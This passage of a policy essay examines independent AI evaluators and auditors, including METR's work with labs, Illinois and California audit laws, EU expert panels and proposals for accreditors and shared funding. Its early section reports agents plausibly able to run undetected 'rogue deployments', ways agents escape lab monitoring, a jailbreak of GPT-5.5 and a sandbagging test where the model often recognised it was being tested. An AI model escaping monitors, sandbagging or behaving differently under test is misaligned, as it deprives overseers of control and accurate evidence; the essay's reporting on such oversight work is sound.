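The network's guidance leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how agents behave over long tasks, and studies of how likely a model is to misbehave. These are some of the main subjects METR, Apollo Research and AISI work on. The network plans to cover agents next. The guidance also sets no rules on evaluators' finances. That is a missed opportunity, because governments do not sell frontier models and are better placed than the labs to say which financial ties are unacceptable.

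### Evaluators that published unwelcome findings

Evaluators with close ties to labs have still published findings that the labs probably did not welcome. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. The report also documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

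In March 2026, a METR employee reported several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, METR published a similar study of OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that, when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since begun monitoring these training runs for its most capable models.

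Other evaluators have done the same. OpenAI's playbook reports that AISI found a single attack method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The playbook also cites Apollo Research, which tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to restrict it. The model still answered correctly, but this is less reassuring because in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test of its alignment.

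The Hugging Face report was not lenient either. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found it far more revealing than OpenAI's own account. He was disappointed that OpenAI had said so little about its decision-making and safety culture. Wijk and colleagues could not supply this information because their seven questions were about the agents and the test.

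These examples show that an evaluator with ties to a lab can criticise it. They cannot show how often evaluators hold back, because outsiders do not see the findings a lab refused to release or the investigations it turned down. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing work based on access to unreleased models. OpenAI says it reviews such publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its reasons for refusing. One excerpt exempts noncommercial research on versions already public. An evaluator could therefore repeat a test after release and publish the result, though by then the model would already be in use.

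### Access with fewer conditions

Evaluators have good reasons to accept some of these ties. According to OpenAI's playbook, when AISI raised the computing budget for one cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator that refuses free computing and cannot afford to buy its own may therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is. Some tests are also impractical for outsiders to run. OpenAI trained its downloadable model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve. It asked METR and others to review the methods, and said that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments.

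Long relationships have also improved the terms. In its 2024 post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had no right to share findings from that early work outside the labs, and it had not tested the final version of GPT-4. Two years later, METR could publish a long report on an embarrassing incident, with a statement on what OpenAI had removed. The October study examined OpenAI's monitoring, although the July agreement had excluded safeguards. An evaluator that had refused the July agreement because of its narrow scope might never have been able to examine that monitoring.

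However, OpenAI granted all of this voluntarily and could withdraw it. METR admits in its footnote that it has to think about being invited back while it writes up an evaluation. Secrecy adds to the problem by limiting who inside METR can question a judgement. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

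Comparing METR's proposal with the final agreement suggests that OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation more by controlling its scope than by providing free credits. The credits let three people analyse far more evidence than they could have read, but the scope kept them from asking how OpenAI had trained the agents or whether its safeguards had failed. OpenAI could have given the same access with less control by supplying the records and computing and letting METR choose the dates and questions.

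A developer and an evaluator could also agree on standard questions before any incident. The developer would not yet know which answers would embarrass it, so it would have less reason to leave out particular questions. METR's July proposal contains a first draft of these questions.

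## Laws that call for AI assessors before a profession exists

METR investigated OpenAI's agents by invitation, so OpenAI could decide which dates and questions to allow. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws that give outside assessors a formal role, and the Illinois law also entitles them to see a developer's documents. But few organisations have ever done this kind of work, and the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) says the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist".

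Illinois requires large AI developers to hire an assessor and leaves them to find one. California doesn't require developers to hire an assessor, but it is deciding who may work as one.

### Illinois: compulsory audits from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The yearly audits start a year later, or 90 days after a developer first reaches this size if that is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had similar safety laws, but neither requires audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

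Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as its model helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses its own safeguards. The assessor checks whether the developer has written the framework, followed it and published the required reports. The developer therefore writes much of the standard it is assessed against, and one that promises little may pass more easily than one that makes precise commitments.

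The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires assessors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Assessors need not have audited an AI developer before, so a large accounting firm might qualify by hiring a few specialists, some of whom would probably come from the labs. Assessors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although nobody has agreed on such standards for catastrophic AI risk.

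Neither the developer nor the assessor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make its payment depend on the result. But the developer still picks and pays the assessor. The audit rules don't stop a developer from hiring the assessor's staff soon after an audit, or stop people who have just left a developer from auditing it. Instead, the audit report must list everyone involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

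The assessor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This is much better than METR's position at OpenAI, which gave it access as a favour. The developer can still make the assessor read documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for secrets such as a model's weights, but an assessor that can't take notes may struggle to defend its findings later.

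The developer, not the assessor, must publish the report within 30 days. It may first remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. The state also receives a redacted copy under the Act, so officials may have little more evidence than the public when they judge the quality of an audit. Anthropic had proposed more openness in June 2026, with the evaluator publishing its own review of the developer's risk report and commenting on whether the redactions were appropriate.

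Illinois does not approve assessors. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation, such as failing to get an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. These penalties apply to the developer, so an assessor that does a careless audit mainly risks its reputation.

Law firms are already advising developers on how to prepare. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests reviewing which parts of the process legal privilege could protect. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows why a developer might want its assessor to word findings gently. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one. But if the same assessor carries out both the trial and the official audit, it will be judging whether its own advice worked.

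The developers had some influence on these rules. According to Rewind 93.5, a broadcaster, legislators clarified assessors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of secrets after Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others raised concerns. They also delayed the law from 2027 to 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill. Legislators have good reason to ask developers how to protect their secrets, but developers also have an interest in who may audit them.

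### California: designated assessors without a state standard

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI assessors. He said that "recent incidents" had confirmed the need for safeguards (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). One of the laws, SB 813, creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are assessors the state designates because they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks.

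The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The law sets no date for the first designation, so California could meet the deadline without having any IVOs.

An applicant must show that it is competent and describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency has to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, but it doesn't have to write a standard for AI systems, so each IVO will partly propose its own. Two state-designated IVOs could apply different tests to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

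The agency must consider whether an IVO has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed party's control. An IVO may charge the assessed party market rates, but can't accept a payment that depends on the result. It should also have no "operational or management dependence" on the assessed party. The agency will have to decide how this applies to an evaluator such as METR, which accepts free computing power from AI companies and needs their permission to test unreleased models. It could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators if it reads the phrase strictly, but a loose reading would leave their main source of dependence in place.

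The agency can act against an IVO for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Every year the IVO must report changes in its governance and any funding changes that affect its independence. These reports could help the agency notice when an IVO begins to rely on one client, if agency staff read them. Gujarat's regulator received plenty of audit reports but had too few staff to use them properly.

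The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies before it settles its criteria. Competitors may stop one another from writing rules that favour a single lab, but they are less likely to oppose rules that suit them all, such as tight limits on what an assessor can see.

No developer has to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit that followed a standard "identified" under the law, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives developers a modest reason to buy an audit, far less than an early version of the bill offered them.

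### How SB 813 lost its standards

Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and Fathom, an organisation that advocates IVOs, sponsored it. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill. Every version of the bill kept Fathom's idea of private assessors with a public licence, but legislators changed who would write the standards.

Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how the bill changed. At first, the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have proposed a plan for reducing AI risks, set its own requirements and certified the models that met them. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise.

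Because that protection could have been very valuable, developers would have had good reason to look for the least demanding certifier. Certifiers would have competed over the standard itself as well as how strictly they applied it. By contrast, FSC wrote the rules its assessors applied, though they could interpret them generously. The attorney general would have set conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for the plans, which might have limited the harm.

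By the summer of 2026, the bill had split the work between a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, which would have written the standards, and assessors, who would have applied them. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 1 hearing, describes two levels of standard. The lower would have covered compliance with state law, and IVOs would have used the higher to identify systems substantially safer than the law required.

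The commission would have had seven members, including two from businesses that develop or use AI, an academic, a representative of workers and the attorney general. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. That was a fair criticism, although a commission can hire staff and consult specialists. The committee's analysis suggested more staff and working groups to draft individual standards.

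Amendments on August 24 kept the working groups but removed the commission and the state's duty to write standards. They gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed these changes in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill.

Under the final law, a certificate no longer creates a presumption in the developer's favour, which was the worst feature of the early version. But the law also drops the clearest separation of roles that any version of the bill contained. The state will decide who is competent to assess AI, while the content of an assessment will come from existing standards, the working groups and the assessors themselves.

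### California's register

AB 1405, the other California law, covers more assessors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version covered only audits that a state statute required, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. California had no such requirement for private companies' AI systems, so few auditors might have registered at first.

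To register, an assessor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, and a description of its services and how it works. It has to name the standards it uses and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. It doesn't have to pass an exam or show earlier audits. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement, but assessors have to display their registration number in all advertising, and some customers will probably take the number as a sign of quality.

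The rules on independence apply both to the assessor and to its staff:

- An assessor can't audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a tie.
- It can't audit its own work, including controls that it designed or operated for the company.
- Its staff can't seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit.
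- It can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

These rules are stricter than those in Illinois, but weaker than earlier versions of the bill, which would have barred an assessor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets an assessor start negotiating a job with a lab as soon as the audit ends. An assessor who hopes to do that has a reason to avoid upsetting the lab during the audit, even if negotiations are banned until it is over.

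A longer ban could also have made it harder for assessors to hire, because people who understand frontier models are scarce and some might have refused to work for an assessor if it meant giving up a job at a lab for a year. A reasonable compromise would be to ban moves only for the lead members of an audit team, whose judgements matter most. The agency might be able to do this itself, because the law lets it adopt further professional standards on independence.

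A licensed accounting firm can meet the law's independence rules by following California's accountancy law and the AICPA's professional code and standards for such work. These rules are established, and accountants should not have to follow two conflicting codes. But accounting firms also appear to be exempt from any stricter independence rules that the agency adopts later. The AICPA would then set the independence rules for accounting firms, which are likely to be among the largest assessors, while also promoting AI assurance as work for its members.

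### Who can report an assessor

Any individual may report misconduct by a registered assessor through the agency's website, even if they aren't a customer and don't live in California. An organisation such as a campaign group can't file a report in its own name, but one of its employees can. The agency must keep reports for as long as the assessor stays registered and for ten years afterwards, so it can see whether complaints about the same firm recur.

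AB 1405 also protects the assessor's employees. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the assessor has broken the law, it can't stop them from reporting this to the agency, the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. This matters because an employee may be the only person outside the lab who knows that a manager softened a report.

California's agency may investigate a report but doesn't have to, and the person who made it has no right to a decision. RSPO's complaints panel, despite its delays, must decide the cases it accepts. If California's agency finds a violation, it can remove the assessor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the assessor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. If the assessor is an accounting firm in good standing, the California Board of Accountancy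 investigates instead and reports back to the agency.

Outsiders may also have little to report, because AB 1405 requires the assessor to give its audit report to the company, not to the public. The report must state the audit's limits, such as missing evidence or restricted access, which outsiders would need to know to judge the audit. Unless another law makes the company publish the report, people are more likely to complain about an assessor's conduct than about whether its verdict was right.

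The register could also be expensive for a small field. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 assessors registered and split the lower estimate equally, each would owe $100,000 a year, which an accounting firm could afford but a small nonprofit might not. California can avoid the problem by subsidising the register in its early years or by charging assessors according to their income.

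### Is it too early to register assessors?

The Business Software Alliance called SB 813 premature. California had not decided which uses of AI needed an outside audit or what such an audit should examine, so the association saw little sense in designating assessors. It also feared that a state designation would give credibility to assessors with untested methods. It wanted California to use international standards and existing accreditation instead.

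The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups had objected to AB 1405 for a different reason, arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked agreed procedures, rules of conduct and enough resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who would face legal consequences for misconduct.

In reply, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treated the lack of an AI auditing profession as a reason to act. Earlier versions of four other bills, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required independent audits, but none of those requirements became law. In its analysis, the committee suggested the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, which standards they must use, and how they stay independent. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group,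 argued that the lack of standards for who is qualified to audit would become harder to defend as AI systems grew more capable.

Together, the two objections could delay both audit requirements and auditor qualifications, because legislators would need qualified auditors before requiring audits, and required audits before deciding who is qualified. The MSC went ahead despite both problems, and its first audits began before it had accredited any assessors.

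The Business Software Alliance's worry about unearned credibility is more convincing. The August amendments probably made this problem worse, because the state may now designate assessors who have no state standard to apply. The Alliance had welcomed the removal of those standards. It prefers ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but a certificate is weak evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

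TechNet's letter may not reflect the views of every member. OpenAI had supported compulsory audits in Illinois, and EY, another member, is an accounting firm that could sell audits. Some companies may prefer one clear requirement to several state schemes. TechNet warned that states could end up with conflicting rules, citing a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. An assessor might also seek designation in the state with the easiest test.

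### Virginia and Washington

Virginia considered licensing IVOs and then decided to study the idea. According to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), the original bill would have had the state's information technology agency issue the licences. The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) instead has a legislative commission on technology evaluate whether a licensing framework is feasible. The commission must consider existing standards, ways of testing whether safeguards work, other states' practices and the cost.

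The law firm Williams Mullen gives November 1, 2026 as the deadline for the commission's report. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. A study is an easy way to learn from California's mistakes. However, the would-be IVOs and the labs know most about the subject, so the commission will have to judge advice from organisations with a stake in the outcome.

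The White House accord of September 29, 2026 calls for outside assessors but doesn't define who qualifies, as Schellman's chief executive complained. A developer could therefore choose a firm that already consults for it and still call the result an outside assessment. Illinois at least bans financial interests and asks for some evidence of expertise.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal centre would license IVOs, set their rules on conflicts of interest and suspend them if necessary. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The centre would also receive the audit results, so it could compare the work of different IVOs. Illinois, which doesn't license its assessors, will find that harder.

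### Europe's assessors and its panel of scientists

The EU's AI Act has detailed independence rules for "notified bodies", the assessors that national authorities designate to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. These are mainly some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, including software that screens job applicants, the provider checks its own system.

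A notified body must be independent of the provider of the AI system it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessment staff can't be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. It can't sell consultancy that might compromise its judgement. The authority that designates it can't sell assessments or consultancy either. A notified body's decisions must be open to appeal.

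These rules address several of the conflicts of interest at AIUC. They don't address the oldest one, which is that the provider usually chooses the notified body and pays for its work. The rules also make it harder for notified bodies to find staff, because an engineer who builds high-risk AI systems can't also assess them, even though that engineer may know more about how they fail than a full-time assessor does.

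For general-purpose models, the Act also creates a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts chosen by the European Commission. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and can alert it to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

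Panel members must be independent of AI providers, take no instructions from anyone and publicly declare their interests. No developer can end the panel's work by cancelling a contract. But declarations don't reveal shared assumptions or old friendships, and few people have both deep experience of frontier models and no recent tie to a company that builds them.

### What to build first

The laws and proposals differ most in what they put in place first.

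| First step | Example | Still missing at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Illinois SB 315, the White House accord | Agreed criteria and a body to approve assessors |
| Register | AB 1405, with designation under SB 813 | Agreed criteria and customers who must buy audits |
| Standards | SB 813 before the August amendments | Assessors who have applied the standards |
| Public experts | The EU's scientific panel | Enough people for routine assessments |

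Compulsory audits give people a reason to become assessors. But if few assessors exist on the starting date, each will depend on a handful of clients. If six developers had to hire from three competent assessors, each assessor would have two clients on average, and losing one would halve its income from these audits. Scarcity could also help assessors, because a developer facing a legal deadline can't easily replace a strict one. Which effect is stronger will depend largely on how easily less competent firms can enter the market, and the Illinois rules on competence are not demanding.

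The first assessors in Illinois will also decide what "generally accepted" practice means, because no one has done this work before them. If they learned their trade at the labs, the labs' view of a good safety test may become the norm before anyone has compared it with an alternative.

A register takes much less expertise to run, because officials can record who the assessors are, who has complained about them and which methods they use without being able to test a frontier model themselves. A register is therefore a sensible early step in a field with few experts. The danger is that an agency with only a few registered assessors may hesitate to remove one that does bad work, as FSC had reason to hesitate over SGS, because removal under AB 1405 shuts the firm out of all covered audits. The power to suspend an IVO under SB 813 is more flexible.

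Writing the standard first would let outsiders judge assessors against it, but would take scarce experts away from assessing. The experts with the most time for committees often work for large companies. Standards can also arrive late, as when ISO and IEC published their requirements for AI assessors about two years after ISO/IEC 42001. Starting with a short, provisional standard that the state revises after the first audits would probably work better than waiting for a complete one.

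Public experts could check the work of private assessors from the start, which no other approach offers. But governments would have to recruit them from the same pool as labs and private assessors, often for less than a lab would pay. A panel of 60 can question a developer's evidence or repeat part of an important test, but it can't carry out every assessment. If its members also work for private assessors, they may review their colleagues' work. The EU requires members to be independent only of AI providers, so their declarations of interest have to disclose ties to assessors.

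In the United States, demand for AI assessors will probably arrive before California's system for approving them is in place, whatever California intended. The Illinois audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, which is also California's deadline for its IVO criteria and a year before California's register has to open. AB 1405 states that it doesn't delay audits that other laws require earlier. The firms that audit developers for Illinois in 2028 may therefore be the most experienced applicants when California designates its IVOs. California must also consider assessors' existing practices when it writes its criteria, so these firms could help define the requirements they later have to meet.

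## Proposals for an accreditor and shared funding for AI assessors

Developers will begin hiring auditors a year before Illinois requires them to. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They agreed to this under the White House accord, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes as self-regulation. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so some auditors may start before the companies have standards for them to check.

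Three proposals would take some of these decisions away from developers. One would create a body to oversee auditors, another a federal clearinghouse to assign them, and the third a shared fund to pay them.

### What assessors lack

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, interviewed professional AI assessors. Its *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* lists four institutions that the field lacks: rules on independence, standards of practice, accreditation and clear liability. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present. Brown, of BABL AI, would build accreditation first, because clients can't tell which firms can do the work. A large company that needs an assessor therefore tends to call one of a handful of well-known firms, which protects those firms from newcomers without requiring them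 to pass a test.

Nobody knows who would pay if an AI system passed an assessment and then caused serious harm. Assessors have much less money than developers, so a single lawsuit could ruin an assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that assessors may sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an outside check. It recommends legal protection for assessors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as this doesn't leave both the developer and the assessor free of liability.

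The lack of agreed criteria also affects assessors' independence. Chowdhury helps the client define "good" in every engagement, which can suit an unusual product well but gives the client a say in the pass mark. Fathom takes no donations from corporations, including AI labs, so it has less reason than an auditing firm to exaggerate these gaps, but it does have a policy to promote. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* outlines the system it favours, in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed private assessors compete to check whether they are met.

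*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing fixed standards for AI audits can do harm, because they multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. In under a year, for example, ChatGPT got a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and a connection to an image generator. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model so that they could carry out plans with many steps. Earlier audits had not tested for this, because people had assumed that a model that only produced text could not do it.

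Manheim and colleagues therefore want a permanent board that keeps revising the methods and standards for audits. Auditors would examine how a company collects data, trains its models and handles safety concerns, as well as the finished model. The board would consult developers, auditors and people harmed by AI. Other industries already have bodies that do parts of this. For example, drug regulators inspect manufacturers and publish the results, and nuclear regulators look at a plant's safety culture as well as its equipment.

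Labs release new models so often that there is a strong case against fixed standards. But a permanent board can also be slow, as the two-year wait for ISO/IEC 42006 showed. If a board revised its criteria very often, nobody could compare this year's audits with last year's. It could avoid this by keeping a small set of tests unchanged and revising the rest.

Good procedures are also not much use if the audit covers the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, 2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper calls for assessments to cover the most consequential causes of risk and the harms that affect people most, and warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more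 to protect AI companies than the public. An accreditor that checks only whether assessors followed their procedures could miss all of these failures.

### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes the most ambitious oversight body. Brundage, who now runs AVERI, was previously head of policy at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026), so even the plan for an independent overseer comes partly from a former lab employee.

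The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it after the accounting scandal at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. An AI version would be a non-profit that writes standards for auditors, accredits them, inspects their work, and can fine them or revoke their accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards. Because the non-profit would be outside government, it could pay higher salaries than a public agency, which would help it compete with the labs for staff.

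A significant share of the board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. These members would have less to gain from lenient rules, but they may rely on the staff for technical advice, and the staff would probably come from the usual small pool of experts. The body would get its money from several sources, and several governments might appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control it.

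This body would write standards and also admit assessors, as FSC did before it created ASI. The conflict of interest should be smaller here, because the body would have no label to promote and wouldn't benefit from a high pass rate. Its standards would also mainly cover how to carry out an audit, while how safe a model has to be would depend on laws, industry practice and the developer's own commitments.

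Individuals would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialities such as biosecurity or alignment. An organisation would qualify through its credentialed staff and its quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited tasks, such as technical analysis, which would let newcomers learn on real audits instead of at a lab.

Brundage and colleagues especially want to train academics. Graduate students and professors already have many of the technical skills, and some would welcome the extra income. Training them is probably the quickest way to find assessors who have never worked for a lab, although graduate students may hope to join one soon.

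To check the quality of an audit, the body could have a second assessor repeat it with the same access. It could also measure how often different assessors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A repeat is more informative if the two teams trained in different places. The developer would have to open its systems twice. Because the model might change in between, the first contract should require the developer to keep a copy of the version the first team tested.

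The proposal does less to change who pays. In most cases a developer would still choose and pay its own assessor, though the assessor would be accredited and the contract would use standard terms. The assessor would give the full report to the developer's board and sometimes to a regulator, and the public would see a summary. The oversight body might later inspect the work. The developer could influence the result most easily, because it decides who gets the next contract. The governments that approve the standards and the experienced assessors who help write them could also distort the system.

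*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests limiting how much of an assessor's income can come from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but the frontier AI industry may be too small for those limits. If an assessor worked only for all six companies in the White House accord and earned the same from each, each would provide 16.7% of its income, which is above both limits. The paper accepts that AI may need a higher limit, and notes that assessors could also take on clients outside frontier AI.

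Appendix G of Brundage and colleagues' paper lists other possible payers, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and an industry-wide levy. Each has drawbacks. Insurers, for example, have little reason to care about harms they don't cover. A hospital that paid for an audit would also help every other hospital using the same model, so each might wait for another to pay. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these arrangements work and did not recommend one. Even the Gujarat trial could not isolate the effect of changing who pays.

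The paper called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The six companies in the accord have the same deadline for hiring auditors of their own choosing.

### A federal clearinghouse

Even under proposals to license assessors, developers would typically select and pay their own assessor, as AI Frontiers points out. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced in July 2026 to succeed the Great American AI Act draft, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

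The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse, rather than the developer, choose the assessor for each audit. The clearinghouse would accredit assessors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and use those fees to pay the accredited assessors it assigns. The memo also proposes that the funding support firms that are new to the market.

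This would break the link between the developer's satisfaction and the assessor's next job more completely than Brundage's proposal would. However, the assessor would depend on the clearinghouse for its accreditation, income and clients. Unless audits were assigned randomly, an official could punish an awkward assessor by sending it fewer or smaller audits, without revoking its accreditation, which might attract attention.

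Political interference is a danger for the clearinghouse. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and limited their use of expertise, leaving them more open to partisan influence. It still proposes direct government oversight of the clearinghouse. There is a reasonable case for this, because private assessors would still do the technical work, and an official would have to influence several of them to control the results. The case would be stronger if separate bodies handled accreditation and assignment.

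Developers could also pressure the clearinghouse by threatening to leave, since the fee is voluntary. RSPO lost some of its power over palm oil companies in the same way. A state or federal law could reduce this pressure by accepting only audits that the clearinghouse assigned. Developers could then avoid the fee only by breaking the law or staying out of that market.

### A fund that the labs pay into

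*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, leading companies had capital expenditures of between $19 billion and $100 billion:

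0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million.

If six companies each paid the lower amount, the fund would have $57 million. That is a lot for a field whose best-known evaluator, METR, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people. Contributions would also grow with the industry under this formula, although a company could pay less by classifying some of its data centres as serving other products.

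Under this plan, companies would pay into the fund, and the non-profit that administers it would pay the assessors. The non-profit would take advice from industry and civil society and set the rules on who qualifies. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period, a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

The founding companies would have the most influence, since they would provide the money and probably help write the fund's first rules. They could use the eligibility criteria to keep out a strict assessor without naming it. The administrator would also need their contributions every year. Controlling the money wouldn't give the administrator control over assessors' access, which the Frontier Model Forum's guidance leaves to developers. The Forum's members would have to give up some of that control for the fund to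 work as intended.

Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The example shows that an industry can inspect itself seriously. But a factory owner whose boiler explodes usually loses the factory, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model may fall on people unconnected to its developer. AI companies may therefore want less inspection than the public does. Philanthropic money could make the fund somewhat less dependent on AI companies.

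### Forty qualified people

All three proposals need assessment staff who are not too close to the labs. A common safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which someone who has left a company can't assess it or, under stricter rules, any company in the industry.

Suppose there are 40 qualified people in the field, and 30 of them worked for one of six labs in the last two years. These numbers are invented, as are the two spreads of former employers below. If a two-year rule bars all recent lab staff from assessing any lab, 40 − 30 = 10 people remain. A narrower rule bars people only from assessing their own former employer, so for each lab

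eligible people = 40 − that lab's recent former staff.

In the even spread, five of the 30 came from each lab. In the uneven spread, 25 came from Lab A and one came from each of the other five.

| Two-year rule | Even spread | Uneven spread |
|---|---|---|
| Recent lab staff can't assess any lab | 10 for every lab | 10 for every lab |
| Recent lab staff can't assess their former employer | 35 for every lab | 15 for Lab A, 39 for each other lab |

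*Frontier AI Auditing* gives six examples of specialities in which auditors might qualify, so ten people would average fewer than two per speciality. With so few, a second team could hardly repeat an audit without borrowing members of the first.

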